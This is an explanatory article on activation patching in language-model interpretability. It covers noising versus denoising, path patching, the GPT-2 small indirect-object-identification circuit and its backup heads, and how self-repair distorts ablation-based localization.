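# Activation-Patching Localizations That Proved Incomplete or Uninformative

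## Activation patching and the three claims it is used to support

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores its activations, the intermediate values it computes. The researcher then runs the network on another input, replaces one activation with the stored value, and checks how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, where it is also called interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis.

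Activation patching is mainly used to support localization, the claim that particular components of a model are responsible for a behaviour. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines localization as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, and leaves aside what those parts compute.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was an early use of activation patching in language models. Older methods, such as training a small classifier to predict some property from a model's activations, could show that information was present but not that the model used it. Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2, a family of OpenAI language models, prompts such as "The nurse said that". In their worked example, the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio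 of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt, set individual neurons to the values they take under "man", and measured how much of the shift came through each neuron. They ran a similar test on attention heads, using sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, and found that changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all 144. Whether such a result shows that the bias is located in those ten heads depends on details of the experiment.

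### What there is to patch

GPT-2 is a transformer that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. In each layer, 12 attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each token separately. Heads and MLP layers read from the residual stream and add their output to it, so the final vector is a sum of contributions. A final matrix turns that vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which determine the probabilities of the next token.

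Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct token ("Mary") minus its score for the wrong one ("John"). GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences. Probabilities are exponential in the logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

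The logit difference suits patching because components add to it more or less linearly, and because anything that raises the logits of both names equally cancels out. Probability is less suitable. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

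### Three runs on one sentence

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the experiment as three runs, which are as follows for the Mary-and-John sentence.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a version in which the information needed for the answer is missing or changed. Replacing the second "John" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". If the model handles this sentence as well as the original, the logit difference, still counted as Mary minus John, comes out near −3.56.
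3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation, say the output of one attention head, with its value from the clean run. Everything after that head recomputes.

Suppose the patched run gives a logit difference of 0. Zhang and Nanda divide the recovered amount by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0 + 3.56) / (3.56 + 3.56) = 0.5

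On this scale, 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Repeating the procedure for every head gives the usual patching plot, a grid of layers by heads in which a few squares stand out.

The 0.5 may be misleading, though. It corresponds to a logit difference of 0, which means that the model assigns the two names equal logits. A patch could produce that by carrying half of the right information or just by disrupting the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive and advise looking at the two logits separately.

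The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much, since patching can only find components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that deal with the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence identifies components that represent the language, and may miss those that recall the fact.

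### Noising, denoising and ablation

The experiment above, which patches clean activations into a corrupted run, is called denoising. In noising, the researcher patches corrupted activations into a clean run and looks for patches that break the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether they are necessary to maintain it.

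Noising is close kin to ablation, which removes a component's contribution by putting something uninformative in its place. The options differ in what they put there:

- Zero ablation uses zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average as a constant offset.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average over some reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who gave what to whom and keeps the grammar.
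- Resample ablation uses the component's value on another prompt. With a matched corrupted prompt it is the same thing as noising.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, prefer mean and resample ablation because both keep activations near their normal range. Both methods remove only the information in a component that varies across the prompts. Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its key words, as in causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda found that, on the Mary-and-John task, they identified different sets of heads when they added noise than when they replaced words.

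### Direct effect, total effect and path patching

When a researcher overwrites a head's output, the logits can change by more than one route. The head's output goes straight into the final sum, but later heads and MLP layers also take it as input and may respond to it. The direct effect is what the component adds to the output by itself. The total effect is how much the output changes when the researcher replaces the component and lets everything after it recompute. (Vig and colleagues use the words differently: their total effect is the effect of changing the prompt, and what comes through one patched component is its indirect effect.)

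Path patching separates the routes. It replaces a component's output only along chosen connections and leaves the others alone. Wang and colleagues introduced it for attention heads, counting as direct any route from a head to the logits that bypasses the other heads, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to arbitrary sets of routes. They illustrate the idea with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, that add to a residual stream:

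output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route through the network. Feeding the corrupted input only to the copy of f₀ outside f₁ gives the first layer's direct effect, while feeding it to both copies of f₀ gives the total effect. Ordinary patching always changes both copies, so it cannot distinguish a component that acts only through a later component from one that acts directly on the output while a later component adjusts the signal.

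### Where noising and denoising disagree

Noising and denoising are not symmetric, as Heimersheim and Nanda's simplest example shows. Two components, A and B, feed a third, C, and only C connects to the output. In the version here, which uses invented numbers, A and B each have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and C adds 4 to the logit difference when it switches on. C switches on in an OR circuit if either A or B is 1, and in an AND circuit only if both are. For comparison, the last column gives a plain sum, in which A and B add 2 each.

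| Experiment | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, no patch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Noise A only, or B only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Noise A and B together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A only, or B only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Denoise A and B together | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the OR circuit, noising A leaves the logit difference at 4 because B keeps its clean value and can keep C on alone. The same happens when B is noised, so a researcher who noises one component at a time concludes that neither matters. Denoising either one raises the logit difference from 0 to 4. In the AND circuit, noising either component destroys the behaviour, while denoising either one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. Noising and denoising give the same picture only for the sum.

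Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove a general version for networks of AND, OR and additive gates. Noising fully recovers AND gates but not OR gates, and denoising does the reverse. They also note that most methods for finding circuits (subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out a task) rely on noising, so those methods are most likely to miss redundancy. They propose running both and comparing the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, connections that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and additive connections appear in both, provided the two searches use comparable thresholds. In the language models they examined, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function.

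Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem with OR gates to the counterfactual theory of causation associated with the philosopher David Lewis, on which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been absent without it. When two causes are each enough to produce the effect, neither passes that test, yet it would be odd to say that nothing caused the effect. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they intervene on one component at a time.

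### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers often summarise this by saying that noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does. The rule holds only relative to the state of the rest of the network. Noising tests whether the model can do without A's clean value while everything else is clean. In the OR circuit it can, but if B is already disabled, the model needs A. Even a clear drop is ambiguous when the corrupted prompt has its own answer, because the patch both removes the evidence for "Mary" and inserts evidence for "John".

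Denoising instead misses components that the model needs but that work equally well on the clean and corrupted prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Both prompts call for a country, so patching does not identify the components that signal this.

Denoising a late component also restores what earlier components contributed to it. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuits, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already reflects the head's output. The circuit needs the head, but this result makes the head look dispensable. A successful denoising patch therefore identifies a cross-section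 of the circuit, one place through which the needed information passes.

Null results are the easiest to misread. The guide for non-experts in *PatchLens* (2026) includes the rule that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". That inference fails in the AND circuit, where denoising A changes nothing even though A holds half of what C needs.

Patching every combination of components would settle most of these questions, but GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Researchers therefore patch one component at a time, or a few chosen groups.

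### Three claims from one plot

A patching plot with a few bright squares tends to end up supporting three claims of very different strength.

**This component matters on these prompts.** A clear effect in either direction is good evidence for this claim, once the researcher has ruled out that the patch merely damages the model. The claim covers only the prompts tested. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour by its dataset and caution that an accurate account on one dataset does not in general carry over to another.

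**These components are all that matter.** A sweep over single components cannot show this, as the OR circuit shows. The usual test is to patch everything outside the proposed set and check that the behaviour survives, and plausible sets can do badly on it. In a two-layer model, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the minimal account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The routes named in that account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss, and adding further routes raised this to 48.6%.

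An explanation can also pass the test while leaving out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and takes the OR of their results. Either circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, so an explanation that names only one would miss the other. They therefore added a completeness criterion, which requires the circuit and the model to still behave alike when the same parts are removed from both. Self-repair in real models complicates this further, because later components make up for part of what an ablation removes.

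Researchers can also miss components when they measure effects only on the final output. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small open language model. The circuit contained a feature for "next item in a sequence" with nothing feeding into it. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the model's answer, Mueller found a chain of detectors, first for single numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

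**This is the place to intervene.** Researchers have used patching results to choose where to edit language models, not just to explain them. But patching swaps an activation for one run, whereas an edit changes weights that the model uses on every later prompt. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that activation patching identifies where information takes effect during a run, which may not be where the weights that produce it are. Patching the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit restores the answer, but that alone does not show which weights to change to get a different one.

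Two well-known results test the stronger claims. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task lists 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, so we can use it to check how close a careful patching study comes to finding everything that matters. Causal tracing localized factual recall to particular MLP layers, and later experiments checked whether those layers are the place to intervene.

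## The indirect-object-identification circuit and the gaps its authors reported

Wang and colleagues chose a task with one clear answer and a short procedure for finding it. In each sentence, an opening clause introduces two people, and one of them then gives or says something to the other, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call the repeated name ("John") the subject and the other name ("Mary") the indirect object. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete the sentence with the indirect object. They built the sentences from 15 templates, with random first names, places and objects and with the two names in either order. GPT-2 small ranks the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, and gives the indirect object an average probability of 49%.

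A three-step algorithm is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The paper's claim is that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads carry out this algorithm. (The conference abstract by Wang and colleagues gives the number as 28, but the paper lists 26.)

### Working back from the output

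An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each token up to that point. It turns the matches into attention weights that sum to 1, then uses them to copy a weighted average of those tokens' value vectors to the current token. Earlier heads can therefore influence a later head by changing its queries, keys or values.

Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards. At each stage they path-patched the connections from every earlier head to the parts of the model they had just identified, and looked for heads whose patch changed the logit difference. This was a form of noising in which the replacement activations came from a sentence with the same template but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

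A head's label gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from 0. By patching heads' direct connections to the logits at the final token, Wang and colleagues singled out five heads. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally push the model towards the right answer, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three place an average of 59% of their attention on the indirect object. To test whether they copy the name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the representation of a name through each head's weights, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these three the Name Mover Heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 have the same attention pattern but lower the logit of the name they attend to, so they are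 called Negative Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads hedge the model's predictions, and later work gives a fuller account.

**S-Inhibition Heads.** Wang and colleagues next investigated why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They patched the connections into the Name Movers' queries, which pointed to heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four together, the Name Movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". They therefore called the four S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject.

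These heads send two signals to the Name Movers, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Randomising the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Inverting the position signal while leaving the name signal intact took it to −0.99, so that the model now ranked "John" first. A simple sum described all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

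logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 when original and −1 when inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 when random.

The S-Inhibition Heads attend mainly to the second "John", yet their output contains the position of the first, so earlier heads must supply that information. Patching the connections into the S-Inhibition Heads' values identified four such heads. Two are Duplicate Token Heads (0.1 and 3.0), which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are Induction Heads (5.5 and 6.9), which attend from the second "John" to the word after the first. They locate that word using the output of two Previous Token Heads, which record the preceding token at each position. Three more heads with less distinct attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) act through the S-Inhibition Heads' keys.

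Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads to check that the position signal starts there. Changing the position information produced at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-Inhibition Heads, while changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop.

The table puts the classes in the order in which they act, and includes the Backup Name Movers, which this search did not find.

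| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | same signal as the Duplicate Token Heads, by another route |
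| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final token | second "John" | turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final token | "Mary" | raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final token | "Mary" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final token | varies | take over when the Name Movers are gone |

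The first three classes correspond to step 1 of the algorithm, the S-Inhibition Heads to step 2 and the Name Movers to step 3.

### The backup heads

Every class contained several heads with similar functions, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any similar heads. They ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, which have the largest positive direct effect on the answer. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

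Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching with the Name Movers ablated. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. They excluded heads that already belonged to another class, kept the eight with an effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary, and named them Backup Name Mover Heads.

The original paper describes the backup heads in their own section and counts them among the circuit's 26 heads. Some accounts wrongly treat them as a later correction. The later work was on why heads behave this way.

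Four of the eight backup heads behave much like ordinary Name Movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 mostly attends to the first "John" and copies it, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. The negative heads' negative effect also shrank after the ablation, and that of 10.7 turned positive, so the backup heads are not the only source of the compensation.

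Two more recent papers measured the size of these effects. One of them, *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026), used one of the IOI templates and found that ablating the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 0.46 and ablating the backup heads lowered it by 0.35. Ablating both groups together lowered it by 1.87, more than twice the sum of the separate reductions. A researcher who ablates one group at a time would therefore underestimate the importance of both.

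Erramilli found an even larger interaction with the negative heads. Averaged over eight sentence forms, ablating the Name Movers reduced performance by about 0.30, but by 2.13 when the negative heads had already been ablated. The Name Movers therefore looked dispensable in large part because the negative heads suppress less when the Name Movers' output is no longer there to suppress.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested more directly whether the backup heads compensate for the loss of the Name Movers. In their setup, ablating the Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they ablated the Name Movers again but held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

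### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

After discovering the backup heads, Wang and colleagues could no longer assume that path patching on the intact model finds every component of a circuit. They proposed three criteria for checking a circuit.

Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. To run the circuit alone, they mean-ablate every head outside it, using averages from the sentences with three unrelated names. Averages from the IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, because every IOI sentence repeats one. F is the mean logit difference, and C∖K is the circuit with the heads in a set K also ablated.

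- **Faithfulness.** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The circuit alone should do about as well as the model.
- **Completeness.** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so that the two still match after losing the same heads. They call this quantity the incompleteness score.
- **Minimality.** For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every head should make a difference in at least one situation.

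In their imagined model, two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, are joined by an OR. If the logit difference is 4 when either works and 0 when neither does, a researcher who has found only C₁ will measure F(C) = F(M) = 4, which is perfect faithfulness. If K is the whole of C₁, removing it leaves nothing of the researcher's circuit, so F(C∖K) = 0, but the model still has C₂, so F(M∖K) = 4. The incompleteness score is the difference, 4, which shows that the researcher's circuit is missing something.

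The same example shows why the definition of minimality includes the set K. Suppose the researcher now proposes both circuits. Ablating one head of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ still works, so every head looks unnecessary when ablated alone. If K is the whole of C₂ and is ablated first, ablating that one head takes the logit difference from 4 to 0.

Some later work defines completeness differently, requiring that ablating the circuit destroy the behaviour. Chen and colleagues show that, under their definitions, the smallest faithful circuit needs only one branch of each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit needs every branch of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate, so neither test can replace the other. Wang and colleagues' version of completeness is stricter because it includes faithfulness as a special case. When K, the set of nodes removed from both the circuit and the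 full model, is empty, the incompleteness score equals the faithfulness gap.

### How the circuit scored

**Faithfulness.** The model's logit difference was 3.56, and the gap between model and circuit was 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. This figure depends on the choice of ablation. Given that choice, it rules out the possibility that the listed heads are far too few to do the task, but not that other heads can do it as well. F is also an average over sentences, so overshoots on some can cancel shortfalls on others. The table of minimality results in the appendix does not match the 87% figure, since it gives the circuit's logit difference before any further ablation as 2.62, which would be 74% of the model's.

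Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with one that has half as many heads, 13, and omits the backup heads, the negative heads and the three heads with blurry attention patterns. They describe the smaller circuit's faithfulness gap of 0.1 as comparable to the full circuit's, though the gap is smaller. Someone who judged circuits by faithfulness alone would have preferred the smaller circuit and never looked for backup heads.

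**Completeness.** A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. They chose the set K in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets at random. All the incompleteness scores were small. This is weak evidence, because a random subset contains half of the circuit on average. With that much gone, circuit and model may both do badly, in which case they agree for an uninteresting reason.
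- They ablated one whole class at a time. These scores were small too, which is more informative. If unlisted heads could fully stand in for, say, the S-Inhibition Heads, the model would have kept working while the circuit failed. The smaller circuit did much worse on both the random sets and the classes, with the model well ahead of it after the same ablations.
- They searched for bad cases. Starting from an empty K, a greedy search repeatedly drew ten random heads from the circuit and added the one that most increased the incompleteness score. It found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. (That this matches the 87% for faithfulness is a coincidence.)

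The greedy result shows that the circuit is incomplete. The two runs differ only in whether everything outside the circuit is ablated, so a gap of 3.09 means that unlisted heads, or listed heads at other positions in the sentence, matter a great deal once the heads in K are ablated.

The sets mix heads from different classes, so it is hard to say more about what is missing. One consists of two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. Another has one negative head, one Induction Head and both Previous Token Heads. The greedy search also found similarly large scores for the smaller circuit, so the 13 extra heads brought no clear improvement on the hardest test.

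No ordinary sentence switches off such an odd collection of heads, so the gaps may be weak evidence about how the model normally works. But Wang and colleagues also found the backup heads through artificial ablation, and they included those heads in the circuit. It would be inconsistent to count heads that appear under one artificial ablation and ignore whatever appears under another.

Gong and colleagues tested one K, the three Name Movers, and compared how much removing them lowers the logit difference in the circuit and in the model. The gap between the two drops was 0.47 for a circuit without backup heads and 0.30 for the published circuit, so the published backup heads closed a little over a third of it. Adding instead the eight heads whose ablation effects grew most after the loss of the Name Movers reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50.

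Each of the 26 heads passed the minimality test, which required that ablating the head, after removing some set K of other heads, change the circuit's logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's. For example, ablating Induction Head 5.5 after the other three Induction Heads lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. Ablating 9.0 or 11.9 had a much smaller effect, lowering it from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the researchers had removed the other name-moving heads and the negative heads.

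This test shows that every head on the list has some influence on the task, but not that each one helps. The score is an absolute value, so a head also passes if the circuit does better without it. Name Mover 9.6 passed this way, since removing it after the other two Name Movers had been ablated raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

### What the paper left open

All three tests concern which heads belong to the circuit and do not test the connections between them. Variengien, one of the paper's authors, tried a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with values from other prompts along every path that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Inside the circuit, he preserved only the direct interactions between heads. The logit difference was 22% of the original, with a spread of ±64 percentage points. His best guess was that the circuit is one of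 the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many more paths matter and nobody has a short description of them.

The MLP layers are another gap. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads because only heads move information between tokens, and they left all 12 MLP layers running whenever they tested the circuit. The 87% is therefore the score of 26 heads plus every MLP layer. Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any one of the others did little, but ablating all 11 together took the logit difference to −1.1. Much as in the OR circuit, testing the later layers one by one makes each look unimportant. Wang and colleagues left their role for future work.

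Wang and colleagues also say they skipped some checks on individual heads for lack of time. They inferred the role of the Duplicate Token Heads mainly from attention patterns. Two of the three showed the expected pattern on sequences of random tokens, but the third, head 0.10, did not. The researchers did not examine the weights to see whether these heads detect matching tokens and copy their positions. Induction Heads were known for predicting how a repeated sequence continues, but in this circuit they supply a position, and the paper does not establish how. It also does not explain what makes the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John", or what the model's normalisation layers contribute.

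The paper's evidence on other models is limited. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, a small set of heads again acted directly on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later reproduced the circuit in that model and found that about 78% of the most important heads were the same for a different task, naming the colour of an object.

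### Prompts built from the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested whether their explanation of the model could predict where it fails. If the circuit finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the correct name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence that mentions the indirect object again. In one example, "Mary had a good day" comes after John and Mary go to the store and before John gives away a bottle of milk. As a control, they used the same templates but made the extra sentence about the subject.

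| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject ("John") | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object ("Mary") | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the errors come from repeating the right name, as the circuit predicts, and not from the extra sentence itself. Wang and colleagues concede that the prompts are simple enough that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort.

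The result also counts against the algorithm as they state it. In these sentences both names occur twice, so step 2 should discard both and leave nothing to output. GPT-2 small still ranks the right name higher about 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand why, but they noticed that on these prompts the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This pattern could not have appeared in the sentences they used to find the circuit.

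## Self-repair: why removing a component can hide its role

Backup heads making up for the loss of the Name Movers is one example of self-repair, which also occurs in other models and tasks. Self-repair makes the drop in performance after an ablation a poor guide to what the ablated component was doing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as the part of the output change that the head's own missing contribution does not explain:

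self-repair = change in output − change in the ablated head's direct effect

Rushing and Nanda measure the logit of the correct next token, but the formula also works for a logit difference. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit difference. Ablating it changes its direct effect by −4, so if nothing else changed, the logit difference would fall by 4. If it falls by only 1, self-repair is −1 − (−4) = 3. A negative result for a helpful head means that later components contributed less without it, which they count as downstream breakage, not repair.

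### What an ablation sweep misses

The table shows one way those 3 units could arise, again with invented numbers. Head A promotes the right answer. Head B is a backup that does nothing while A works. Head N lowers the logit of whatever A promotes.

| Head | Direct effect, intact model | Direct effect, A ablated | Change in logit difference when ablated alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | −1 |
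| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| N | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | |

Ablating A removes 4, but B then adds 2 and N stops subtracting 1, so the net drop is 1. A researcher who ablates one head at a time would credit A with only a quarter of its direct effect, rank it equal to N, and miss B.

Measuring direct effects in the intact model captures A's full direct effect but misses B. It also assigns no effect to heads that act only through other heads, as the S-Inhibition Heads mostly do. To find B, the researcher has to ablate A first and then look for heads whose contribution has changed. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads this way.

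Gong and colleagues tested how well ordinary methods identify backup heads in GPT-2 small. They ranked the heads by several scores and computed the chance that a randomly chosen backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head. A useless score would give 0.5. Single ablations gave 0.60, and the best gradient-based score on the intact model gave 0.67. Ranking heads by how much their ablation effect grew after the Name Movers were removed gave 0.94. They also proved that no score computed for each component on the intact model alone can always separate a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because the two can look identical until another component fails.

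Sweeps over large models often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from gradients instead of running it. The method multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output score, which introduces error because it assumes the model responds linearly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of this error to nonlinear responses in the rest of the network. Their second-order correction cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, but it only brings the estimate closer to the true patching result, which self-repair also distorts.

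### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) extended the evidence for self-repair from one small model on an artificial task to a much larger model recalling facts. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time at the last token, replacing the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

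The researchers expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

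The late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also contributed to the repair by lowering it less when an attention layer that promoted that answer was removed. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation there was nearly proportional to the removed layer's original direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit explained 92% of the variance, and almost all the repair came from the MLP layers.

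Wang and colleagues had guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off activations to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. The Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout. Dropout may still encourage backups in models trained with it, which the Chinchilla experiment could not test.

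### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, an open language model, on one million tokens of its training text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the average change in the correct token's logit with the head's average direct effect on that logit. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. They found the same in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, mostly in later layers.

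Repair was rarely complete. Rushing and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring, because a search for circuits only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important head should still stand out even after repair shrinks its score. This reasoning does not hold when repair is nearly complete, as with the Name Movers, or when a head's score is close to the cutoff.

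Self-repair also varies widely around these averages. Across 5,000 tokens in Pythia-410M, the loss of the same head could be barely repaired on one token and overcorrected on another, so that the model did better without the head. For head 20.14, which has a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect hardly predicted what ablation would do. Researchers therefore cannot correct an ablation score by assuming that a fixed share of every head's effect, say 70%, is repaired.

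Some of the repair turned out to have nothing to do with other heads or neurons. Before computing the logits, the model applies layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale S that grows with the vector's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, because a head that strongly promotes the answer tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream. The model then divides by a smaller scale S′, which magnifies everything that is left. For a head with nothing after it except the normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

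Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, which means the 2% change in scale repaired 38% of the loss.

Ablating one Pythia-160M head shrank the normalisation scale on most of the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest: 91% of them under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average. Their summary describes the figure as a share of the repair, but they calculated it as a share of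 the direct effect.

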